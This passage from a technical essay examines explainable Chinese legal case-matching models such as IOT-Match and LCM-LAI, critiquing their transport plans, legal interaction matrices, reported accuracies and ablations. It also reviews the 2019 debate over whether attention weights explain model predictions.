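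$$\mathbf{A}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{A}} \sum_{m,n} a_{mn} c_{mn} + \gamma \sum_{m,n} a_{mn} \log a_{mn}$$

where every row of $\mathbf{A}$ must sum to $1/M$ and every column to $1/N$. The second term is called an entropic regulariser. It spreads the earth more evenly, and it allows a fast solution known as Sinkhorn scaling. The program puts $\exp(-c_{mn}/\gamma)$ in each cell, multiplies each row by whatever number gives it the right sum, and does the same for each column. Fixing the columns upsets the rows, so it repeats the two steps until both are right. Softmax attention stops after the first step.

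In an ordinary transport problem, the costs are known and the plan is not. Training IOT-Match involves the inverse problem, which gives the model its name (IOT stands for "inverse optimal transport"). The experts' alignments take the place of the plan, and the program searches for costs that would produce something like it. It computes a plan from the current costs, compares this with the labels, and adjusts the networks to reduce the loss, which amounts to

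$$-\sum_{m,n} \hat{a}_{mn} \log a^*_{mn}$$

Only aligned cells contribute to this sum, since $\hat{a}_{mn}$ is 0 for every unaligned cell. The loss does not directly penalize moving earth to a cell the expert left blank, although that earth is then unavailable for an aligned cell in the same row or column. This suits incomplete labels, and Yu and colleagues expected their experts to have missed many real correspondences. Two other loss terms train the type predictions and lower the transport costs between sentences of the same predicted type.

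The model counts a cell as aligned if its value reaches a threshold $\tau$. Three text generators, one for each matching label, then write candidate explanations. They receive the rationale sentences, each with a marker that gives its type and whether it has a counterpart, but the marker does not identify the counterpart. A classifier predicts the matching label from the rationale sentences and the candidate explanations.

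Removing the rationale sentences makes the predictions less accurate. But before the classifier runs, the model discards the pairings that a heat map displays, so swapping the matches of two aligned sentences would not change the classifier's input.

### Sentences with no counterpart

In the transport problem, every sentence must send out all its earth, even if nothing in the other case resembles that sentence. Suppose the first case has one sentence about forging a card and one about crossing the border, and the second has one about forging a card and one about confessing. Moving earth between the two forgery sentences costs 0, each of the other three routes costs 3, and $\gamma$ is 1.

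After the first row step, the border sentence splits its half of the earth evenly, 0.25 to each sentence of the second case, because both are equally far away. The forgery sentence has meanwhile sent 0.48 to its twin, whose column now holds 0.73 when it has room for only 0.5. The confession's column holds just 0.27. The column step shrinks the first column and stretches the second, and further rounds lead to this plan:

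| | Forging a card | Confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a card | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Crossing the border | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Crossing the border now appears to match confessing as strongly as one forgery matches the other, but only because the better match had no capacity left. In a heat map of the plan, the two cells would be equally dark.

In the earlier attention example, sentence B was always 10 further away than sentence A. The transport plan for that example has exactly one sixth in each of the six cells, so it shows neither A's closeness to sentence 1 nor B's distance from every sentence it is compared with.

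A threshold does not reliably remove false alignments. For each of the 16 sentences in Ruan's case, the model distributes a weight of 0.0625 over 8 cells, so the largest cell must hold at least 0.0078. On ELAM, Yu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01. Any threshold up to 0.0078 would give all 16 sentences a counterpart, while the expert gave one to only two. The model can still discard sentences that it does not classify as rationales. Yu and colleagues' heat map for this pair has few dark cells and agrees well with the expert's, so the chosen threshold may have been near the top of the range.

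Yu, Pang and colleagues (2022) criticise this requirement in *Optimal Partial Transport based Sentence Selection for Long-form Document Matching*, a paper with the same lead author. They move only a fraction of the earth, because two documents can match as a whole even when most of their sentences do not. In the toy example, moving half the earth without the entropic term would fill only the cell for the two forgeries. They tested the idea on citations and plagiarism.

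Researchers working on non-legal text have looked for similar remedies. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (2020) found that plain optimal transport often produces alignments too dense to interpret, and added constraints that keep most cells empty. *SCOUT* (2026), a text classifier, uses a version of optimal transport that can leave irrelevant passages unmatched.

### What an accuracy of 86.82% could mean

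Yu and colleagues compared the experts' labels with the rationales that five models extracted. They treat the result as a measure of plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with what people consider a good reason.

| Model | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| MLMC | 68.37% | 95.30% |
| MT-H-LSTM | 68.91% | 95.18% |
| Optimal transport without inverse training | 83.09% | 90.97% |
| DecAtt | 83.09% | 94.33% |
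| IOT-Match | 86.82% | 96.26% |

MT-H-LSTM and MLMC come from research on pairing the arguments in peer reviews with the authors' replies, and DecAtt uses attention to align sentences. IOT-Match has the highest score on both datasets, but neither the paper nor the project's code page, *IOT-Match*, defines what the scores measure.

The averages that Yu and colleagues publish for each dataset allow a rough check. They are enough to estimate the score of an answer that needs no model at all, namely that nothing has a counterpart:

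| What the score might count | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell of the grid | 98.8% | 99.97% |
| Every sentence | 81% | 97% |
| Rationale sentences only | 74% | 65% |

The score probably does not count cells, because an empty grid would then beat all five models on both datasets. If it counts sentences, IOT-Match improves on an empty answer by about six points on ELAM but does not improve on it on eCAIL. If it counts only rationale sentences, IOT-Match improves on an empty answer by a large margin on both datasets.

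MT-H-LSTM and MLMC both score below the empty answer in every row for ELAM. That can happen if a model marks far too much, and MLMC's published heat map is dense.

The tie at 83.09% is also suspicious. It could be a coincidence, a copying error, or a sign that both models gave one and the same answer for every item, in which case 83.09% would be how often that answer is right in the test set. The rough estimate of 81% for sentences is close enough to make this last explanation possible, although DecAtt's heat map for the example pair is dense rather than empty.

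The table is fair evidence that IOT-Match comes closer to the experts' labels than the four alternatives do. It does not show that the model finds 87 out of every 100 alignments. Measuring how many it finds would require precision and recall on the aligned cells.

### Training with a tenth of the labels

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained IOT-Match with only 10 to 20% of the alignment labels, and it remained competitive. This is useful because alignments are expensive to collect. The model's heat map for Ruan and Zhou comes from a version trained with 10% of the labels.

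The result may mean that the model learns legal correspondences from few examples, or that little is left to learn once it has sentence types and similarity of meaning. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Alignment is defined by sentence type and similarity of meaning, and the experiment reduced only the alignment labels. The model could still learn the rationale types from the experts, and its sentence vectors came from a language model pretrained on legal cases. Transport without inverse training scores only 3.7 points lower on ELAM, which also supports the second explanation, provided that 83.09% is not just the score of a constant answer.

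*Explainable Legal Case Matching via Graph Optimal Transport* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor model that links cases and law articles in a single graph and aligns the parts that belong to each case. The paper reports better matching, rationale extraction and explanations than earlier models. Links to articles should help most when two sentences fall under the same rule but describe different events. Labels that require similar meaning will contain few such pairs, so they are a poor test of this advantage.

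### When the alignments contradict the prediction

Yu and colleagues also supplied ELAM to a 2022 competition in explainable case matching. In *An interpretable similar case matching framework for legal applications*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the competition's 1,000 labelled pairs to build a simpler, modular system. The first module picks out the rationale sentences of each case, and the second predicts the matching label from them. The third estimates the probability that each pair of these sentences aligns, and keeps the pairs above 0.5. Because it scores each pair separately, a sentence with no counterpart can remain unmatched.

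The competition scored alignments by F1 on the aligned pairs, so a prediction with no aligned pairs scores zero. The alignment module scored 86.6% when tested alone, but Lin and colleagues may have calculated that figure over both aligned and unaligned pairs. In the full system, the alignment module depends on which sentences the first module selects. The full system's interpretation score of 82.1% is the average of its scores for finding rationale sentences and for aligning them. If it found the sentences about as well as the first module did alone (92%), its alignment score would be about 72%.

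Lin and colleagues improved on the competition baseline's interpretation score of 22.4% by almost 60 points. The matching score rose by about six points, from 65.4% to 71.7%. The baseline predicted labels nearly as well, even though it mostly selected the wrong sentences.

In one example, two defendants had each organised people to sell blood. The experts aligned three pairs of sentences, which appear to cover the recruiting, the court's finding of guilt and, again, the confession. Both systems correctly predicted a match, but the baseline found only one of the three alignments and added two wrong ones.

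Separate modules can also contradict each other. The system sometimes predicted a match or partial match without finding any aligned sentences to support it. Lin and colleagues added a rule that changes the label to a mismatch when this happens, which raised the matching score by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The alignments determine the final label only in those cases. Otherwise, the user sees alignments from one module beside a label from another.

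The rule works in only one direction, so the system keeps a predicted mismatch no matter how many aligned sentences it finds. This is probably sensible with these labels, since two defendants can confess to unrelated crimes in nearly identical words.

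## What the matrices of a law-article model captured and missed

IOT-Match can learn alignments only if experts have marked some. Xu and colleagues wanted legal information that was easier to collect, so they used the law articles that Chinese courts cite in their judgments. Their model is LCM-LAI, short for "Legal Case Matching Network with Law Article Intervention".

An earlier model, Law-Match, also uses law articles, but it must be given the ones that apply to each case. A judge searching for similar cases often hasn't decided which articles apply. LCM-LAI therefore learns to predict them, using the articles that the courts cited as the correct answers during training. After training, it needs only the text of the two cases. On ELAM, LCM-LAI's F1 score for the matching labels was 75.57%, compared with 72.55% for IOT-Match and 72.35% for Law-Match.

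### From law articles to a matrix

LCM-LAI computes two interaction matrices for each pair of cases. One is the semantic matrix described earlier, made from distances between sentence vectors that a small network $f$ has transformed. The other is the legal matrix, which compares sentences by their scores on law articles. The model learns a vector $\mathbf{m}_k$ for every article $k$ and uses it to score every sentence $i$:

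$$\lambda_{ik} = (W_q \mathbf{m}_k)^{\top} (W_k \mathbf{h}_i)$$

Here $W_q$ and $W_k$ are trained matrices, and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the sentence's vector after a recurrent network has added information from the surrounding sentences. Xu and colleagues keep only articles that apply to at least ten cases in a dataset, which leaves 42 for ELAM. Each ELAM sentence gets a list of 42 scores, $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i$, which they call its law distribution, although the scores can be negative and need not sum to one.

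Each cell of the legal matrix is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$c^{(L)}_{ij} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i^X \cdot \boldsymbol{\lambda}_j^Y}{\lvert\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i^X\rvert \, \lvert\boldsymbol{\lambda}_j^Y\rvert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose there are only three articles, on drugs, guns and theft. The sentence about drugs in a safe might score (4, 1, 0), the one about drugs on a bicycle (3, 0, 1), and the one about guns in a safe (1, 4, 0). The cosine is 0.92 for the two drug sentences and 0.47 for the two safe sentences, so the drug sentences are rated more similar, as a lawyer would want.

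The scores get their legal content from the prediction task. For each article, the model applies a softmax to the scores of all the sentences in a case, uses the resulting weights to combine the sentences into one vector, and compares that vector with one computed from the article's text. To predict Article 348 well, the model has to give high scores to sentences that indicate drug possession. A sentence can indicate possession by describing it, but the word "methamphetamine" alone might be enough.

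The article-prediction task does not fully determine the legal matrix. The softmax compares sentences on one article, so adding the same number to every sentence's score on that article doesn't change the predictions. But it can change the legal matrix, which uses the cosine between two sentences' scores across all the articles. For example, two sentences from different cases with scores of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every score of every sentence leaves the article predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.99. The model can produce such a shift if its sentence vectors share a component. Only the training on matching labels, which also depends on the legal matrix, discourages it.

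Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved a related result for simple linear models. With one common training method, stretching some dimensions of one set of learned vectors and shrinking the same dimensions of the other can change the cosines arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. Rescaling the two factors of $\lambda_{ik}$ this way would leave the scores unchanged, so the proof does not apply directly. But Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks, and the added constant is one way it can arise.

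A softmax turns the legal matrix, like the semantic matrix, into attention weights. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no weight in a row can be more than about 7.4 times another. If one sentence out of 15 matches perfectly (cosine 1) and the other 14 have cosines of 0, the match gets a weight of 0.16 and each of the others gets 0.06. About 84% of the mixture then comes from sentences that do not match. The published formulas include no scaling factor to sharpen these weights, so a heat map of the cosines may show much stronger contrasts between sentences than the weights contain.

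### Background sentences that look legally alike

Many sentences in a judgment have no connection with any particular article, such as those giving the defendant's address or the date of the hearing. Suppose one of them scores (1, 1, 1) on three articles and another scores (0.9, 1, 1.1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1 + 1.1}{\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{3.02}} \approx 0.997$$

That is higher than the 0.92 for the two drug sentences. The cosine depends only on the proportions of the scores, so two sentences that are equally irrelevant to every article count as a nearly perfect legal match. Scores of (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) would give the same result as (1, 1, 1).

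Xu and colleagues noticed that sentences with very uniform scores interfere with the matching, and added what they call article-intervened attention to counter this. The model averages the text vectors of the articles it has predicted for a case into one vector, $\Phi_X$, and gives every sentence a weight according to how well it fits:

$$\psi_i = \frac{\exp\big((W_h \mathbf{h}^{(L)}_i)^{\top} (W_\Phi \Phi_X)\big)}{\sum_{l} \exp\big((W_h \mathbf{h}^{(L)}_l)^{\top} (W_\Phi \Phi_X)\big)}$$

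Here $\mathbf{h}^{(L)}_i$ is the sentence's vector after the model has used the legal matrix to mix in the other case. The weighted sum of these vectors becomes an extra summary of the case. Ideally, the address and the hearing date get weights close to zero.

This remedy acts after the legal matrix is computed and does not correct it, so the two background sentences still have a score of 0.997 and a dark cell. The classifier also receives the older summary, which is max-pooled from the same vectors without the new weights. The weights can only be as good as the predicted articles. An ELAM case cites about five articles on average, so $\Phi_X$ may blend an offence with rules on sentencing.

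### One pair of computer-crime cases

Xu and colleagues checked whether the matrices make sense to a lawyer by comparing three heat maps with the expert's alignments for one pair of cases from the ELAM test set. The maps show the semantic matrix, the legal matrix, and the legal matrix combined with the article-based attention.

In the first case, Zhong sold statistics software to people who ran gambling groups on WeChat. In the second, Yuan wrote a cheating program for the game *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, and others helped sell it. Both courts convicted the defendants of providing programs for intruding into or illegally controlling computer systems.

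| Sentence in first case | Sentence in second case | What both are about | Expert's label | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | The court's finding of guilt | Aligned | High in all three |
| 11 | 11 | Surrender and confession | Aligned | High in all three |
| 11 | 6 | A rejected plea that the offence did little harm | Aligned | Missed by all three |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Selling the software | Not aligned | High in the legal matrix |

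Xu and colleagues conclude that the model "has some interpretability". Recovering two of three alignments is a reasonable start, but this result covers only one of the 500 test pairs. Those two alignments were also easy to recover, because both sentences numbered 8 name the same crime in nearly the same words, and surrender has its own stock phrases.

According to the expert's labels, the high scores for the fact sentences about selling the software are mistakes. But Yu and colleagues warn that the ELAM labels leave out many real correspondences, and this could be one. Gambling statistics and a game cheat have little in common in everyday terms, but selling either program was part of the conduct that led to the same conviction. A lawyer might well consider this the best legal match in the figure.

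The dark cell might also arise because both opening sentences start with the formula "After the trial, it was found", followed by dates, names and sales, or because their article scores are nearly uniform, as with background sentences. The 42 scores for each sentence would show whether the computer-crime article caused the dark cell, but the figure gives only the cosines.

In the third map, the dark cells again cluster around the expert's labels. The attention meant to suppress background therefore seems to have faded the sentences about what the defendants did.

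### The missed dispute

In both cases, defence lawyers argued that their clients had done little harm to society, and both courts rejected the argument. *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated Chinese judgments, defines a disputed issue as a factual or legal question that the court must resolve and that matters to the outcome. Its evaluators compare issues by legal meaning rather than by wording alone. By that standard, the two arguments raise much the same issue. But they also share much of their wording, so a model that responded only to words would have had a fair chance of pairing them.

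Xu and colleagues blame the article prediction task, which treats defence pleas as noise. These pleas often ask for a lighter charge or penalty, and they don't help to predict which articles apply. Other research on predicting judgments has a similar limitation. *Beyond Guilt* (2024) points out that existing legal language models assign a charge to every input, because no suitable dataset included innocent verdicts. LCM-LAI's formulation likewise assumes that every case cites at least one article. Defence arguments, especially failed ones, do little to improve the predictions of a model trained this way.

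This explanation can be checked against the rest of Sentence 11 of the first case, which rejects the plea and then credits a defendant named Chen with surrendering. Surrender also affects only the punishment, yet all three maps matched it to its counterpart. The difference may be that surrender has its own article, Article 67 of the Criminal Law, which courts cite when they reduce the punishment for it, while a rejected plea adds no article to the list of those cited. So the explanation holds up if it is narrowed from pleas about punishment in general to arguments that do not change the list. In that case, successful pleas with their own article, such as a plea that the defendant was only an accessory, should be easier to match than rejected ones.

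The semantic matrix also missed the dispute, which is harder to explain because its network $f$ takes no part in predicting articles. The prediction task could still affect the matrix indirectly through the BERT encoder that both matrices share, if training adjusts that encoder.

A simpler cause could be that sentence 11 makes two legal points but gets only one vector, while the second case covers the same points in separate sentences. Suppose the rejected plea alone would score (1, 1, 1) on three articles, the surrender alone (0, 4, 0), and the whole sentence the sum of the two, (1, 5, 1). The whole sentence then has a cosine of 0.96 with a sentence purely about surrender and 0.78 with one purely about the plea. It matches the surrender sentence more closely, even though its vector still includes the plea's full scores. The same could happen to the distances in the semantic matrix.

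Both ideas would be easy to test. Splitting sentence 11 in two would give the plea its own row and show whether the model then matches it to its counterpart. Plotting the semantic matrix of a version trained without article prediction would isolate the effect of that task, and Xu and colleagues had already built such a version for another experiment.

The label may also be faulty. ELAM gives each sentence a single rationale type and aligns only sentences of the same type. Xu and colleagues describe the surrender pair as a constitutive element and the plea pair as a focus of disputes, but sentence 11 belongs to both pairs and cannot have both types. If it counts as a constitutive element, the cell for the plea pair should be blank under ELAM's rule.

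Xu and colleagues present the miss as a general shortcoming of their model. They may be right, but one cell is weak evidence. The 500 test pairs contain about 1,300 dispute sentences (1.3 per case), enough to count separately how often the model finds the counterpart of a dispute and of a confession.

### Which sentences the model received

It is unclear what text LCM-LAI received as input. Xu and colleagues write that they used only the fact descriptions of the ELAM cases, but their ELAM figure shows courts convicting defendants, rejecting pleas and giving credit for surrender, none of which belongs in a description of the facts.

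The case texts probably still included the courts' opinions. Their reported average for ELAM is 16.29 sentences per case, the same number Yu and colleagues reported for the original dataset, whose texts include such opinions. If so, one of the two recovered alignments links passages where a court had already drawn the legal conclusion and named the crime. A judge searching for matches to a pending case has no such passage to put in the query.

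If the model did train on facts alone, the figure shows its output on a kind of sentence it had never seen. It would then be unsurprising that the model missed a dispute, and we could infer little about article prediction from the miss.

The model's limit of 15 sentences per case hardly affects ELAM, but it matters a great deal for two of the other datasets:

| Dataset | Average sentences per case | Share that fits in 15 sentences |
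|---|---|---|
| ELAM | 16.29 | 92% |
| LeCaRD | 97.86 | 15% |
| eCAIL | 124.10 | 12% |

LeCaRD is a collection of Chinese criminal cases in which experts judged the relevance of 30 candidates for each of 107 queries. Xu and colleagues treat these as 3,210 pairs for matching, with four levels of relevance. They removed the courts' reasoning from LeCaRD, so the texts the model received may be shorter than the average suggests. They don't explain how the model chooses its 15 sentences.

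The limit is a particular problem for eCAIL, where two cases match if they share more than ten tags. The average case has 12 tagged sentences, and if those were spread evenly through the text, only one or two would fall within the limit. LCM-LAI still predicts 81% of the labels correctly. Either the tagged sentences cluster in the part of the text that the model receives, or the model has learned to estimate how many tags two cases share without receiving most of the tagged sentences. If it is estimating, the interaction matrix cannot show the correspondences that produced the label, because most of them are in text that the matrix doesn't cover.

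### What happens without each part

Removing parts of a model and measuring the damage is called an ablation. Xu and colleagues did this on one of their five divisions of LeCaRD into training and test data. The division was a favourable one, since the full model's F1 score was 74.28% there but averaged 71.24% over all five. The test set had 323 pairs, so the published accuracies convert into numbers of correct predictions:

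| Version | F1 | Correct out of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 74.28% | 239 |
| Without the article-based attention | 73.70% | 236 |
| Without the semantic module | 72.43% | 234 |
| Only the article-based attention | 71.87% | 231 |
| Legal module only, without that attention | 71.82% | 230 |
| Without the legal module | 63.16% | 202 |

The model gets five fewer pairs right without the semantic module and three fewer without the article-based attention. Differences that small could easily disappear if training began from another random starting point. Without the legal module, the model gets 37 fewer pairs right, a substantial effect.

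Without the legal module, the model loses the legal matrix, but also the article prediction task, the sentence vectors trained by that task, the article-based attention, and two thirds of the numbers in its final summary of each case, so the matrix shouldn't be credited with all 37. The result is good evidence that learning to predict articles helps with matching, but it doesn't show how much of the help comes through the matrix.

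A second experiment is a closer test because it changes only the legal matrix. Xu and colleagues replaced it first with cosines computed directly from the legal module's sentence vectors, then with an identity matrix, and then with a random matrix. The original did best, followed by the substitutes in that order. The model therefore benefits from the content of the legal matrix, and comparing sentences by their article scores works better than comparing their vectors directly.

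Surprisingly, the identity matrix beat the random one. An identity matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so it links each sentence of one case to the sentence in the same position in the other, regardless of content. Xu and colleagues suspect that the identity matrix benefits from the standard layout of judgments, which tends to put key circumstances, constitutive elements and disputes in predictable places.

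*SAILER* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this layout and presents a language model that uses it. A judgment generally has five parts: procedure, facts, reasoning, decision and a closing section with details of the court. Chinese judgments have no headings for these parts, but stock phrases mark where they begin. A phrase that Li and colleagues translate as "after identification" usually opens the facts, and "The court held that" introduces the reasoning. In two short judgments on similar crimes, the eighth sentences may well serve the same purpose.

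The experiment does not measure how strong this position effect is. A random matrix might hurt performance by mixing in unsuitable sentences, so the identity matrix could perform better just because it does less mixing. A matrix with the same value in every cell would have been a better neutral comparison.

Still, sentence position is a serious rival explanation for the heat maps. In the computer-crime example, the two recovered alignments are on the diagonal, pairing sentence 8 with sentence 8 and sentence 11 with sentence 11. The missed dispute pairs 11 with 6, which is off the diagonal. An identity matrix, which can be made without reading either case, would have found the same two alignments and missed the same dispute. It would also have marked the two opening sentences, as the legal matrix did. The model's recall is therefore no better here, though its sparser maps are more precise,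 since the identity matrix would have marked up to a dozen cells that the expert left blank.

When two cases differ in length, the diagonal has to be scaled to fit. In ELAM's identity-card example, which compares a 16-sentence case with an 8-sentence one, the expert aligned sentence 8 of the longer case with sentence 5 of the shorter, and sentence 11 with sentence 6. A straight line across that grid pairs 8 with 4 and 11 with 5.5, which is within one sentence of both alignments. A paper that claims a matrix agrees with experts should also report how closely such a line agrees with them on the same cases.

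### Adding expert labels on eCAIL

LCM-LAI normally trains without rationale or alignment labels. On eCAIL, where IOT-Match had done slightly better, Xu and colleagues tried adding them:

| Model | F1 on eCAIL |
|---|---|
| LCM-LAI | 80.89% |
| IOT-Match | 81.90% |
| LCM-LAI with alignment labels | 81.95% |
| LCM-LAI with rationale labels | 82.29% |
| LCM-LAI with both | 83.44% |

On eCAIL, a program derives both the alignment labels and the matching labels from the same tags. Training on the alignment labels therefore gives the model part of the answer, and we would expect a better matching score even if the tags had no legal meaning. So the better score does not show that a matrix which agrees more with experts improves matching.

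It is also unclear whether the matrix came to agree better with the labels, because Xu and colleagues report only how well the model predicts matches. They took the alignment loss from IOT-Match, and this loss ignores blank cells. That works for a transport plan, where a high value in one cell leaves less for the others, but a high cosine in one cell doesn't limit the rest. A legal matrix with a 1 in every cell would therefore satisfy the alignment loss perfectly and be useless as an explanation. The matching loss may prevent this, but checking would require a heat map from the retrained model.

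### From the results to legal reasoning

To get from these results to the claim that the legal matrix shows legal reasoning, one has to accept six premises:

1. The scores depend on how sentences relate to law articles.
2. That relation reflects the conditions in the articles, and not just words that often accompany them.
3. High scores fall on the sentence pairs that experts align.
4. Fact overlap, stock phrases and position would not produce the same high scores.
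5. The matrix contributes to the predicted label.
6. Cases that involve the same articles are alike on the points that decide them.

The first premise is true by construction, except that a constant can be added to the scores. The experiment with substitute matrices supports the fifth premise for whole test sets, but not for any particular heat map. Ablations of this kind can't show whether the dark cells in one heat map affected the label for that pair, which is a question of faithfulness.

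The only evidence on the third premise is one pair of cases, which is too little to estimate a rate of agreement. The fourth premise fails for both alignments that the model recovered, because either wording or position alone is enough to explain them. The link between the two software sales is the only match that might depend on law, and nobody has ruled out other explanations.

None of the experiments tests the second premise. Article scores were more useful than plain sentence vectors, but that would be true even if the model had learned only which words go with which article. Those word associations are nearly all it needs for cases about drugs and guns. In the stolen credit card case, it would have to learn that "stole" points to the article on theft despite the many words about cards and banks, and no published heat map covers such a case.

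The sixth premise does not always hold, as a Canadian example in *ReaKase-8B* (2025) illustrates. ReaKase-8B is a retrieval model that receives each case's disputes and legal reasoning as separate inputs written by a language model. The issue in the query case was whether coercion amounted to duress under section 34(1)(f) of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. ReaKase-8B retrieved a case in which the court had applied the same test, whether the person faced imminent peril, and had reached the opposite result. A model without the written reasoning retrieved a case that also cites section 34(1) but concerned procedural fairness and flawed evidence. In a matrix built from article scores, sentences about section 34(1) could look alike in all three cases.

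## Agreement with experts and influence on the prediction

Suppose a case-matching model consists of two networks that share only their input. The first is trained on experts' alignment labels and produces a heat map that matches the experts' labels in every cell of every test pair. The second counts the rare words that the two cases share and predicts the matching label from that count. A user who sees the label next to the heat map would take the map as the reason for the label, but removing the first network would not change any prediction.

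This heat map is perfectly plausible, because it agrees with what people consider a good reason, but not at all faithful, because it reflects nothing of what determined the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give passages of text as reasons for their outputs, measures the two properties separately. Comparing a model's passages with those that people marked can show that the model's passages are plausible, but not that the model relied on them.

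An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a model matches two cases because the same court decided both, a faithful heat map is dark only in the cell where the two court names cross. Any lawyer would reject that as a reason, but the developer would want to know about it. Serrano and Smith (2019) add in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that even a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation.

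Few real models separate labels from alignments as completely as the imaginary one, although the system of Lin and colleagues comes fairly close by using a separate module for each. In most models the grid has some influence on the label, and the question is how much.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual way to find out is to delete text and run the model again. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the passages offered as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures:

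$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input without the passages. High comprehensiveness means that removing them lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency is read in the opposite direction, since a score near zero means that the passages alone support the prediction about as well as the full text does.

Judgments often state a fact twice, once in the findings and again in the reasoning, which matters for both measures. Suppose one case in a pair has four sentences and the other case stays fixed. In the findings, sentence 1 states that the powder was methamphetamine, and sentence 2 that it was in the defendant's safe. In the reasoning, sentence 3 names the drug again, and sentence 4 repeats that the defendant possessed it. The model gives "match" a probability of 0.90 if its input has at least one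 sentence about the drug and at least one about possession, and 0.40 otherwise.

| Sentences in the explanation | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

Sentences 1 and 2 are enough for the prediction, but removing them doesn't change it because sentences 3 and 4 supply the same facts. Sentences 1 and 3 are not enough, but removing both does change the prediction. The first explanation therefore scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Marking all four sentences gets the best score on both measures without explaining anything, so a fair comparison also has to fix how much text an explanation may contain.

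Deleting sentences also makes a judgment unlike anything in the model's training data, and this alone may lower the model's confidence. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen sentences gives some idea of how large this effect is.

### The attention debate of 2019

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation without any of this work, because the model has already computed them. In *Attention is not Explanation* (February 2019), Jain and Wallace tested that idea on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models read the text in both directions with a recurrent network, then used attention to combine the resulting word vectors into one.

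They first checked whether the words with high attention weights also ranked high on two other measures of importance. The gradient is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and deletion is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. On messages about baseball and hockey, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. For a simpler network that processed each word on its own, the average with the gradient was about 0.65 on both datasets.

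Jain and Wallace then froze the trained networks and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the same negative score of 0.01. A heat map of either set would look like an explanation, but the two words can't both be the main reason for the score. However, when a hospital note contained a few telltale words for diabetes, moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

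Serrano and Smith published a different test in June. They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and reran only the final classification layer. Some of their models put attention on whole sentences, in documents that averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, so the scale is close to that of a case-matching grid. In 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither zeroing the weight of the top-weighted sentence nor zeroing that of a random one changed the decision. When only one of the two changed it, it was usually the top sentence. On one dataset, only the top sentence changed the decision in 8.7% of documents, and only the random one did in 1.3%.

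Serrano and Smith also erased attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. Erasing the highest weights first took fewer steps than erasing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient often took fewer still. For every model with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

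Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in August with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights. A model computes its attention with parameters that it learns together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had cut that connection and found new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the original weights can be meaningful even if other weights give the same output, because attention might be one of several possible explanations.

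Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models in which every word gets the same weight. On two news datasets the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both from the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to find out how much attention varies anyway. For diabetes notes without the diagnosis it varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace less striking.
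- **Reuse in a simpler network.** They gave the learned weights to a network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal ones.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.905. But when they reused its weights in the simpler network, the score was only 0.700.

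The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention contains information about which words are useful for a task. But they also confirmed, using an adversarially trained model, that a working model can reach the same predictions with very different heat maps, and they advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. In their view, whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

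Case-matching models also mix information between parts of a text before comparing them, which caused most of the problems in the 2019 studies of attention. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a recurrent network processes the sentences before the legal matrix compares them, so the score in the cell for sentence 8 may come from something in sentence 7. The 2019 figures do not apply directly to case matching, however, because Jain and Wallace left out models in which two texts attend to each other, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-way classification of single texts.

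### Attention sinks and rival tests

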